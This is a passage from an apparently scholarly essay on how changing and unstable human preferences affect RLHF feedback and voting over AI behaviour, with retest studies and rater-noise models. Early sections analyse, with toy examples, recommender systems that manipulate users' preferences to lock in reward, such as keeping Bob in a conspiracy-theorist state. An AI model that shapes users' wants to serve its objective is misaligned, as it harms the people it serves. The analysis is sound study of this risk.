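But the preferences someone has at the time of the vote may not be ones that she, or anyone else, would want to preserve. Suppose the developer learns Bob's reward function while he is in his influenced state. By that function, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content and, if he drifts back to his natural state, to draw him in again, against the wishes he has at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Another vote does not necessarily undo it, because Bob will vote the same way as long as the system keeps him in the influenced state.

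Scoring by initial preferences can also change the preferences it is supposed to respect. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Left alone, he never pursues poetry, and he would hate being a poet if he became one. A system that maximises his initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he scores every step at −10. There is no limit to how dissatisfied this objective can leave people, because it ignores their later scores.

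### Influence that every version of a person would accept

Some influence is the purpose of a system, as with tutors and therapy chatbots, so a rule against all influence would exclude much that people value. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a test that permits some of it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every cognitive state θ the person could reach,

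where EU_θ is the expected total score according to R_θ. Inaction always passes, since it does exactly as well as itself. ParetoUD adds that the chosen policy must be Pareto efficient among those that pass, which means that no other passing policy does better by one reward function and at least as well by all the rest.

Taylor, another of their characters, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is the worst outcome. Encouraging either career passes the test, even though it changes what Taylor wants.

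Bob's case has no such common ground. Under his natural reward function, each showing of conspiracy content scores 110 points less than doing nothing, so only inaction passes. The same numbers rule out Diana's trainer. In effect, each cognitive state the person could reach has a veto, with inaction as the fallback. The more such states there are, the more likely one of them is to block any given policy, which is a serious problem for a general-purpose chatbot. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. They also point out that each of the other seven objectives can select a policy that leaves the person worse off than having no system, according to at least one of her reward functions.

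### Whether the result is too bleak

A defender of real-time reward could reply that Bob gains more than he loses, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist is the right result. This assumes that his scores in different states are on the same scale, which is as contested as comparing happiness between people. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which this assumption has a strange result. A person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 in her first state, and 25 and 20 in her second, so she prefers inaction by the same margin in both. Over three steps, inaction scores 15 in total, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximising the real-time total therefore overrides a preference she holds in both states, only because she gives higher scores in one of them.

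Scoring the first showing lower than −100 would not solve the problem either. If Bob could exaggerate in his natural state to protect himself, he could exaggerate in his influenced state in reply, and the scores would become more extreme without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a true reward function that could be used instead. Even if one exists, they argue, finding it would require either a correct model of every human bias or a person in an ideal state that no real person attains.

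They accept that there may be no definitive account of what is best for someone whose preferences change, but call themselves "cautiously optimistic". When a friend's wishes change, people can usually help in a way that others find acceptable, even without a theory of how to weigh the earlier wishes against the later ones. Societies also make collective decisions despite theorems showing that no voting rule has every desirable property. Developers might likewise build assistants that make acceptable trade-offs. This is a reasonable reply to despair, but the comparison with friends is limited, because a developer has to choose an objective in advance for everyone who will use the system, whereas a friend deals with one person at a time and can be argued with.

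The model makes the problem look easier than it is by assuming that the developer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. In practice the developer would have to learn both. Carroll and colleagues argue that the assumption strengthens their case, since the difficulty remains even with full knowledge. Their examples are deliberately small, and they prove that each objective can fail, but not that it usually does.

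The need for a "do nothing" baseline is a more serious weakness. Influence, natural evolution and unambiguous desirability all depend on this baseline, and it is often unclear what doing nothing would mean. Researchers who study social media have compared ranking algorithms with chronological feeds, other algorithms, random recommendations and no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of ordinary news as the default in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. For a chatbot, doing nothing could mean refusing to answer, giving the previous model's answer or leaving the person to search the web. Different behaviour would count as influence under each baseline, and different policies would pass the test, so the developer makes a contestable judgment before scoring begins.

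Bob also has no direct way in the model to object to how the system changed him. He can score actions, but not the transition from one reward function to another. Someone who is content with her new views but resents the method that produced them cannot fully express that resentment. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about preferences to the model.

### From one person to a population

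Kanwal and Tran take up that suggestion. They agree that the test of unambiguous desirability pushes systems towards inaction, and they argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should aim to govern it. Their model separates the person's beliefs from her preferences, and the system's actions from the design of the interaction. Designers and institutions control that design, which includes how the options are framed. The system pursues an estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that meet certain constraints. One limits conflict between her short-term wants and her longer-term goals and values. Another requires that she does not reject what happened when she looks back on it with her final preferences.

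The second constraint has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob, looking back as a conspiracy theorist, endorses everything the system did. It protects him only when combined with a constraint that excludes manipulation, which Kanwal and Tran also call for. Their approach lets the system do more than remain inactive, but someone has to define manipulation and decide how much of each kind of change to tolerate, which is the kind of judgment that Carroll and colleagues tried to avoid.

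Both models concern one person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that theirs could also describe a society, with each R_θ representing its members' combined preferences at a given time. The same incentives could then apply to the society. In Parkes and Procaccia's group model, the best rule may begin with decisions that everybody dislikes if those decisions lead people's preferences to agree later.

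Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps an estimate, M, of its user's values, V, and at each step moves M towards V by a fraction λ of the gap between them. The assistant acts on M, which pulls V towards M by a fraction α of the same gap. The values that would serve people best, E, change with circumstances. Users learn from experience, which moves V towards E by a fraction w of the distance at each step.

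Because M is built from the past, the assistant holds people back. If E drifts at a steady rate v and everyone in a group moves together, the equations imply that people's values trail behind E by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ).

Without the assistant's pull, the gap would be v / w. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the gap is three times that size. Raising λ to 0.4 reduces it to one and a half times v / w. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that alignment that does not adapt risks locking in outdated values, and they recommend systems that adapt more readily.

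They also describe trust traps. In their model, people use an assistant more when its estimate of their values is closer to their current values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. A person and an assistant can therefore agree closely and keep relying on each other while both the person's values and the assistant's estimate become less suited to the person's circumstances.

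No system in this model gains by changing anyone, so lock-in can occur without the influence incentives that worry Carroll and colleagues. But the model assumes the assistant's influence on its user instead of deriving it from evidence. It also assumes that each group's circumstances determine a best set of values, E, and measures the lag against E. Tomašev and colleagues say they draw no ethical conclusion from this, and the developer of a real system would have no such E to consult. People disagree about which values suit their circumstances, and a vote is supposed to settle that disagreement, among other things.

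## The view that unstable answers do not undermine a vote

A defender of voting models can accept nearly all the evidence that answers change with how a question is asked and still think the answers are worth counting. On this view, instability is a measurement problem, and statisticians have long known how to learn from unreliable measurements.

### A weak preference is still a preference

In a random utility model, a person has a fixed score for each option. Each time she chooses, a random amount is added to each score, and she picks the option with the higher total. Halpern and colleagues present reward learning as a model of this kind, and the Bradley-Terry formula follows from one assumption about the random amounts. Under that formula, someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, and someone who picks A in 55% has a gap of 0.2. Her inconsistency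 therefore shows how strong her preference is. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe RLHF as a whole as estimating an unobserved utility from noisy comparisons.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading of a constructed preference, and that developers can defensibly train on one. But they name two cases that the model cannot distinguish from a weak preference. One is the non-attitude, in which the rater has no view. A rater like this who always clicks the left-hand response will also pick A 75% of the time if A appears on the left that often. In the other, the rater's answers vary with something irrelevant, such as the wording. Suppose a rater picks A 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under another. An equal mix of the two gives 75%, but a developer who uses only the first wording records a gap of 2.2, and one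 who uses only the second records 0.4. The 75% therefore depends on the chosen mix of wordings as well as on the rater.

Randomising the position of the responses largely deals with the first case. Raters who always click left then split evenly between A and B, which narrows the margin but on average doesn't change the winner. The effects of wording are harder to deal with, because every rater may see the same wording.

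### What averaging removes

The usual argument for averaging is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: there are two options, and voters are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority is more reliable than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Conitzer and colleagues appeal to research in this tradition to argue that voting should make feedback about truthfulness more accurate.

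If 101 independent raters each favour the better response with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose a misleading frame in the instructions lowers each rater's probability to 0.45.

| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater's probability is 0.6 | Majority is right if a shared frame lowers it to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | **98%** | **16%** |
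| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The frame changes each rater's behaviour only modestly, but it turns a majority that is almost always right into one that is usually wrong, and hiring more raters makes the majority wrong even more often.

Not every shared influence does this. If the frame lowered the probability only to 0.55, 101 raters would still be right about 84% of the time, and adding raters would improve their accuracy. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, if raters answer independently once their shared circumstances are fixed, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that those circumstances push each rater's probability of being right below one half as the number of raters grows. If the misleading frame affects one question in five, 101 raters are right on about 82% of questions, and the figure approaches 80% as more raters are added.

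Shared influences also reduce how much each extra rater contributes. If γ is the correlation between raters' votes, the vote share of n raters is about as steady as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Conversely, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports a result by Krishna Ladha that negative dependence between groups can make a majority more accurate. This supports recruiting raters who are likely to err in opposite directions.

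However, in *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. In RLHF, for example, detailed guidelines may help raters judge better, but they also expose every rater to the same influence.

The theorem also applies only if one option is objectively correct. In a later version of their survey, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. It is reasonable for factual questions. For questions of tone or political neutrality, a defender has to say what the majority is supposed to be right about. One possibility is which response people's own considerations favour on balance.

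The rater described earlier has six considerations for A and four for B, and she answers from three that come to mind. She picks A two-thirds of the time, so a majority of 101 raters like her would pick A more than 99.9% of the time. If the instructions always bring one of the considerations for B to mind, her chance of picking A falls to 42%, and the majority picks A less than 5% of the time, even though all 101 raters still have more considerations for A than for B.

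### Modelling the unreliability

A developer can also estimate how unreliable each rater is. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two ways to do this. One multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number for each rater, which is 1 for an ideal rater and 0 for one who answers at random. The other models a rater as switching between careful and random answers.

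*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates the quality of the items and the raters together. *PEBS* (2026) corrects for how each rater uses the scale, because a model fitted to pooled answers describes an average rater who may not resemble any real one. Some models can also detect raters who systematically give reversed answers. But *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) explains that reversing every score and every rater's trustworthiness at once can fit the data equally well, so the modeller needs a reason from outside the data to decide whom to trust.

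Ghafouri and colleagues regard these models as the strongest form of the standard view, and accept that they could in principle accommodate the inconsistencies. But they object that inconsistent answers need different remedies depending on the cause. A developer should discard a non-attitude or give it less weight, but should fix the question if it caused the problem. They also found that less consistent raters judged content less harmful, so the errors do not simply scatter around a common value. Their objection has some force, but a model with a separate mode for random answers already makes part of the distinction they want.

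A shared frame is a more basic difficulty, because the answers alone do not determine how large its effect is. In the earlier example of 100 raters, 40% preferred A to B under the first wording and 60% under the second. In Bradley-Terry terms, A's lead over B was −0.41 and then +0.41. Add a wording effect to the model, and at least three accounts fit these figures perfectly:

- The first wording is neutral and the second adds 0.81 to A's lead, so B is better.
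- The second wording is neutral and the first subtracts 0.81, so A is better.
- Each wording distorts the answers by 0.41 in opposite directions, so the two are equal.

The data show how much the answers differ between wordings, but not which wording to trust. Adding more raters or effects for individual raters would not settle that.

### Whether experience uncovers a preference

People may have settled preferences that they need practice to find. Charles Plott proposed this "discovered preference" hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets & Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden (2024), *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott held that people facing unfamiliar tasks are prone to biases, but that with enough incentive and experience they make choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. Unstable answers would then be early, inaccurate reports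 of those preferences.

Several market experiments support him. Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1993) found that after five rounds of an auction, people's bids generally agreed with their choices. John List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) found that trading experience does much to eliminate the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. But the traders may have been learning about trading rather than about their tastes. In *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"* (2010), Engelmann and Hollard conjecture that uncertainty about trade contributes more to the effect than uncertainty about which good to choose.

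In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested a rival explanation they call shaping, in which people who are unsure what something is worth to them move towards the prices they have just seen. Shaping could explain Cox and Grether's result, because the price in their auction came from the low end of the sellers' asking prices. If sellers moved towards that price, their asking prices for the long shots would fall most, because those varied most to begin with. Reversals would then become rarer without anyone discovering a preference. Asking prices in that experiment did follow earlier market prices.

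The same three economists removed this bias in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007) by setting the price at the median. They had 175 students trade a safer bet and a long shot over six rounds and then choose between the two. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, as Plott would expect, and was no longer statistically significant in the final round's market prices. Preference reversals did not decline overall. Selling prices were inconsistent with choices for 59 students in the first round and 61 in the last. The usual kind of reversal fell from 49 cases to 42, while the opposite kind rose from 10 to 19.

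Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, tested more directly whether markets shape preferences. They gave 204 participants a bet with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50. Before trading, participants guessed the price in another group by picking from a list of ranges. Half saw a list of mostly high ranges, and half saw a list of mostly low ones. In the first round, the average market price was £10.19 in the groups with the high list and £6.90 in the others. After eight rounds, the prices were £6.33 and £4.38. Experience reduced the effect of an uninformative list but did not remove it. Isoni and colleagues still conclude that it is "too extreme" to call preferences completely malleable, and they think their results are consistent with people having underlying preferences of some form.

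Even if Plott is right, rating tasks lack most of the conditions his hypothesis requires. As Loomes and colleagues explain, a market corrects only the mistakes that lose people money. Suppose a bet is worth £5 to someone who offers £8. At a price of £6, she buys at a loss and has reason to lower her offer. At £4 she still gains, and at £9 she does not buy, so she learns nothing from either price. A rater who picks the response she would like less usually loses nothing and may never see the question again. People who use a chatbot every day do gain experience, but the chatbot may be changing what they want as they use it.

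Daniel Kahneman suggested a more modest position in emails that Sugden published. He denied that people have fully consistent hidden preferences, but thought that they often know which of their conflicting answers better expresses their "true self". If so, a developer could ask raters which wording they trust. But Kahneman gave the disease problem as a counterexample. He and Tversky had observed informally that people shown their conflicting answers to it were dumbfounded and found neither version more revealing. Sugden doubts that people's views about their true selves are any more stable than their other answers.

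### Why unstable preferences do not invalidate elections

The political defence is that voters have the same weaknesses as raters. Converse and Zaller documented these weaknesses in studies of public opinion. Campaigns try to form people's preferences, and the wording of a ballot question can influence a referendum. Election results are still binding, so it may seem unfair to hold a vote among raters to a higher standard.

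But an election gets its authority partly from giving everyone an equal say under known rules and letting the losers try again, not only from measuring what people already wanted. A defender who relies on the comparison with elections gives up the claim that the vote found an existing preference, and needs the rating procedure to have comparable merits. Rating tasks usually lack at least three features of a well-run election.

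One difference is that elections have rival campaigns. If the instructions brought one consideration for each side to mind, the rater with six considerations for A and four for B would pick A 62.5% of the time, and a majority of 101 such raters would pick A more than 99% of the time. Competition would almost completely undo the damage from one-sided instructions. This assumes the campaigns are evenly matched, which they often aren't in real elections, but a rating task normally has only one set of instructions.

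Elections are also repeated, and voters live with the results in between, whereas raters may never use the system they helped to train. Developers retrain their systems, but a new vote will not correct the last one if the system has meanwhile led people to favour the earlier result, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

Finally, voters can remove a government, and in some countries an independent body checks the ballot question. Before the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, Britain's Electoral Commission recommended changing a question that mentioned only remaining, and the final version also mentioned leaving. Raters have no such power over a developer who recruits them, writes their instructions and chooses the voting rule.

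A developer could supply some of this by asking opposing groups to draft the instructions, publishing them and repeating the vote later. But the election defence conflicts with the statistical one. Elections normally satisfy anonymity, meaning that swapping two people's ballots cannot change the result. A model that gives unreliable raters less weight violates anonymity. Conitzer and colleagues mention experience and influence from other raters as possible reasons for unequal weights, and leave open whether democratic norms for voting should apply to AI.

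### Whether raters make the same mistakes

The statistical defence depends on whether raters' errors are independent or shared. If they are mostly independent, a large vote recovers what people favour on balance, even when each person's answers are unstable. If enough raters make the same mistake to change the majority, the vote reliably produces the wrong result.

There is evidence that AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters, strongly tend to make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the majority vote of a nine-judge panel was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. People may differ from one another more than these judges do, but the disease problem shows that a single wording can move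 a large share of a group of people in the same direction.

Developers can test for this by randomly dividing raters into two groups and giving each a different wording. With 1,000 raters in each group, independent errors would rarely produce a difference of more than about four or five percentage points, so a difference of 20 points would point to a shared effect. The test would not reveal a misleading assumption that both wordings contain, because the assumption would shift both groups' answers in the same direction.

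## What raters answer when the same question is put again

Developers rarely ask raters the same question twice, so most feedback data cannot show whether an answer was a settled view, a passing one or a mistake. In a few recent studies, researchers repeated questions or searched existing data for people who had happened to answer nearly the same question more than once.

### The same kidney patients, up to ten times

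Vijay Keswani and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, expected gain in life years, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average, and made 60 choices in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and so saw each of these six pairs six to ten times.

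The researchers measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to the same pair of patients that match her more common answer. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the more common one, depending on the pair. Answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less stable when the features were evenly split.

These rates are closer to chance than they look. If a rater tossed a coin every time, and whichever answer came up more often counted as hers, only 34% to 38% of her answers would depart from it on average over six to ten tosses, rather than 50%. If every rater gave her less common answer 20% of the time, two of her answers to the same question would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

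Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just random noise. It was higher among people who weighed more features and slightly higher among those who took longer to answer. It was also higher on pairs that were nearly balanced by the person's own apparent standards. But a random utility model also predicts more instability on nearly balanced pairs, even with a constant amount of randomness.

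Their test of model stability is better evidence that the changes are more than noise. For each session, they fitted a simple statistical model of how each person weighed the features, then checked how often the models from two sessions would choose the same patient in 10,000 random pairs, after allowing for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between the sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Noise alone would make the models disagree, since each was fitted to only 60 answers, but it would not make them disagree more after a week than after two days.

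The researchers split the participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups. The 147 people with stable answers and stable models, and the 49 with stable answers but changing models, came to rely more on their most important feature. Another 55 gave unstable answers although their models changed little. They weighed many features throughout, which may be why they wavered. The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures and changed the weights they gave features from session to session. The evidence for this last pattern is weaker than it seems, because the measure of shifting weights adds up changes across sessions and so can only grow.

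People who rely more and more on one feature may be getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers, or they may be working out what matters to them, which would make their later answers better. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone cannot show which is happening. Asking people how they decide may not help either. Among those who finished all five sessions, the people with the most stable answers described their own weighting of features less accurately on one of three measures, because they named more features than they seemed to use.

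The choices of unstable people were also harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the error rate on new choices was 16 percentage points higher for the group unstable on both measures than for the group stable on both. A language model trained on everyone's pooled choices had a smaller gap of 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group. Noise could explain these gaps, because random choices are hard to predict. It less easily explains why errors for the least stable group increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four sessions tested, which suggests that some people's preferences were changing.

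The sample is large for this kind of research, but 823 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks did not complete three valid sessions. Those who did were probably more conscientious than average, so ordinary raters' answers may be less stable than theirs.

People changed their answers most often on the pairs where they also disagreed most with each other. This matters more for voting models than the averages do, because it means votes are least stable where the majority is thinnest and a few changes could alter the winner.

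### Chatbot replies after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of ordinary chatbot feedback, a very different task from choosing between kidney patients. Participants compared two replies to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one that used personal information about them and one that did not. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

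With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and wider if some of the ten people were much less consistent than others. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may involve a tie rather than a reversal. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five human raters were between a tie and a definite choice. If the same were true here, about 15 of the 24 changes would involve a tie and nine would be reversals.

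The researchers tested their reward model only on the strong preferences. It predicted 73% of them correctly, about as often as people had repeated their own strong preferences.

When asked the same question again, raters may agree with their own earlier answers only slightly more often than they agree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared research reports agreed with one another 71% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare this figure directly with rates of self-agreement, but some of the apparent disagreement between raters could arise because each rater's own answers vary.

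### Four kinds of response

Retests show how often people change their answers, but not why. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to sort answers by cause before combining them. They would require this even when developers fit a separate model to each rater, since that method also assumes that the answers express preferences.

They distinguish non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts (answers that reflect confusion about the task or careless reading) and genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled. To tell these apart, they would check whether a rater answers consistently over time and across different wordings, orders and related items. These checks would all miss a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive.

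They looked for inconsistent answers in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

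Ghafouri and colleagues used software that estimates similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Both shares include differences that may be reasonable. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, the two replies differed, so the person may have liked one better. More than half of the 240 PluriHarms pairs involve prompts that the researchers expected people to score differently. The PRISM share also depends heavily on which pairs qualify. In a robustness check with a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs, 55% were inconsistent.

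### Forty-four repeated items

To exclude such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to 44 in which one person had given different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified each case by hand.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
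| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A routine greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

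These percentages do not show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked the cases for being inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues had earlier looked at 44 instances not selected for inconsistency (a different set, despite the matching number) in which one person had scored identical replies to the same prompt. The median difference between the scores was one point. But those replies had mostly appeared together, so this check shows how precisely people use the slider, not whether their views last.

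The 44 inconsistent cases may have the same flaw. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as scores given on different occasions. But after the opening turn, PRISM showed people two replies from a single model at a time, so some of the repeats may have been identical replies on the same screen. Four of the nine examples they print include a score of exactly 50, which could also mean that someone scored one copy and left the other slider near the middle.

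The classification is partly circular. The researchers reasoned that nobody has a real preference about a routine greeting, so they treated a large difference over one as a non-attitude. That all 18 cases with generic content were classified as non-attitudes is therefore unsurprising. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

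### Two wordings of one request

Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of PluriHarms prompts similar enough to compare, and judged that three pairs were the same request in different words. When a rater scored both prompts in one of these three pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

| Subject of both prompts | Scores more than 30 points apart | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
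|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | **24.2%** | **79.6** | **64.7** |

Large changes were about equally common for the app and the reactor. People's changes mostly cancelled out on the app prompts, moving the average by one point, but on the reactor prompts enough people moved in the same direction to lower the average by 15 points. How often individuals contradict themselves is therefore a poor guide to whether a vote among them would be stable.

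The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, though. To build PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Similar prompts in the dataset are therefore likely to be versions written to differ in harmfulness, and raters who scored them differently may have noticed a real difference. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Three pairs are also too few to generalise from, and a supplementary survey adds little because it had only 15 participants, two of whom (13%) were inconsistent.

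### Whether consistent raters are only strict ones

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For this result they used another measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = (variance of her scores within the theme) / (expected variance of equally many of her scores picked at random).

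No rater answers the same question twice in this test. A low ratio means that a rater gave similar scores to different prompts on the same theme. The prompts vary in harmfulness by design, so a careful rater could easily have a high ratio.

The half of the raters with lower ratios scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. One explanation is that the scale stops at 100. Suppose two raters both score five mild prompts at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and then score five prompts on a serious theme. The lenient rater gives the serious prompts 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. The strict rater would add 40 points to each, but because of the cap she gives 70, 85, 100, 100 and 100. On the serious theme, the lenient rater's ratio is 0.58 and the strict rater's is 0.09. The strict rater looks about six times as consistent, although both raters rank the prompts in the same order except where the cap produces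 ties.

A rater who scores everything near the top gains no such advantage, because her scores vary little on any theme and the two variances shrink together. The advantage goes to raters whose scores cluster at the top only on serious themes. This advantage could explain some or all of the finding that less consistent raters judge content less harmful, which Ghafouri and colleagues use as evidence against ordinary noise models.

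The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. In the simulation, groups of five raters voted on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed 17 verdicts, which would be 11% of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. The published figure may combine the two, since they add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing half the raters at random would also reverse some verdicts, particularly in this dataset, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 84% of the prompts from the middle of the harm range.

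Whatever the correct share is, this filter excludes half the electorate and keeps the stricter half. Deciding whose judgments count is part of aggregation, so measurement cannot be completed before aggregation begins. Ghafouri and colleagues are right that an answer with no view behind it should not count as a preference, but a developer needs a way to detect such answers without favouring one side of the vote.

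### What this means for averaging

Suppose 100 raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, and 20 of them change their answers when the developer asks again. If 12 switch from A to B and eight switch from B to A, A still wins by 56 to 44. If all 20 switch from A to B, B wins by 60 to 40. Retest agreement is 80% in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from that figure whether averaging works.

Much of the instability in the kidney study looks like the harmless kind, because people wavered most on pairs that were nearly balanced for them. The exception is that nearly 200 participants gradually came to rely more on a single feature, which could shift the result of a vote if many of them settled on the same one. The reactor prompts may be an example of the harmful kind, if the two wordings really are equivalent. The averaging defence can therefore hold even though raters often contradict themselves,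 but a developer who relies on it should report both how far the group's total moved between the two rounds and how many individuals changed their answers.

### Telling a changed mind from a slip

A better retest would put each question twice in one session and again in a later one. Inattention should produce as many contradictions within a session as between sessions, whereas a change of mind over the intervening days should show up only between them. Let w be the probability that two answers from the same session differ, and b the probability that two answers from different sessions differ. If slips are random and equally common in every session, the share of people whose underlying preference changed is

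c = (b − w) / (1 − 2w).

In the three-day retest of chatbot replies, 32% of answers changed between sessions, counting moves to a tie as changes. If 32% would also have changed when the question was repeated within a session, nobody had changed their mind. If only 18% would have, which is the rate when people slip on one answer in ten, about 22% had changed their mind. The retest didn't repeat questions within a session, so either is possible. The kidney study did, but its stability score combines those repeats with the ones from other sessions.

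Raters may remember their earlier answer and repeat it, which would make w too low and c too high, so the repeated questions need to come much later and in a different order. A third session would also help, because a rater who has changed her mind should keep her new answer, while most slips will not be repeated. Letting raters state no preference would remove some non-attitudes.

Simple repeats are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to estimate a group's consistency but not an individual's. A rater who would agree with herself 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% on 20 repeats.

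Much longer gaps are feasible too. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years. They judged new conversations with new models, so we can't tell from their scores who had changed their minds. The study would have been partly a retest if it had also included some of the replies they had scored two years earlier.

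## How the format of the question changes feedback data

A rater who gives the same answer every time may still be responding to the way the developer asks. Retests cannot detect this because they keep the question fixed. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that label text in place of people, where repeating a task shows whether the AI annotator reproduces its answers but not how much they depend on how the task is designed. Measuring that requires changing the task. The margin of error on the annotators' estimates grew to ±12.8 percentage points once it included differences between runs, task designs and models.

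Researchers have varied the response scale, wording, layout and order of the questions they give human raters, as well as what the raters know about the purpose.

### Scores and comparisons

Developers can have raters score each response separately or pick the better of two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the two formats give the same ranking. People scored responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, on a scale of 1 to 7. Independently of those scores, people compared the responses in pairs and could call two responses equal. Bansal and colleagues then derived a ranking from the scores, treating equal scores as a tie.

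| Share of 500 pairs | Equal when compared | First preferred | Second preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | **7.8%** |
| Second scored higher | 9.3% | **6.4%** | 14.2% |

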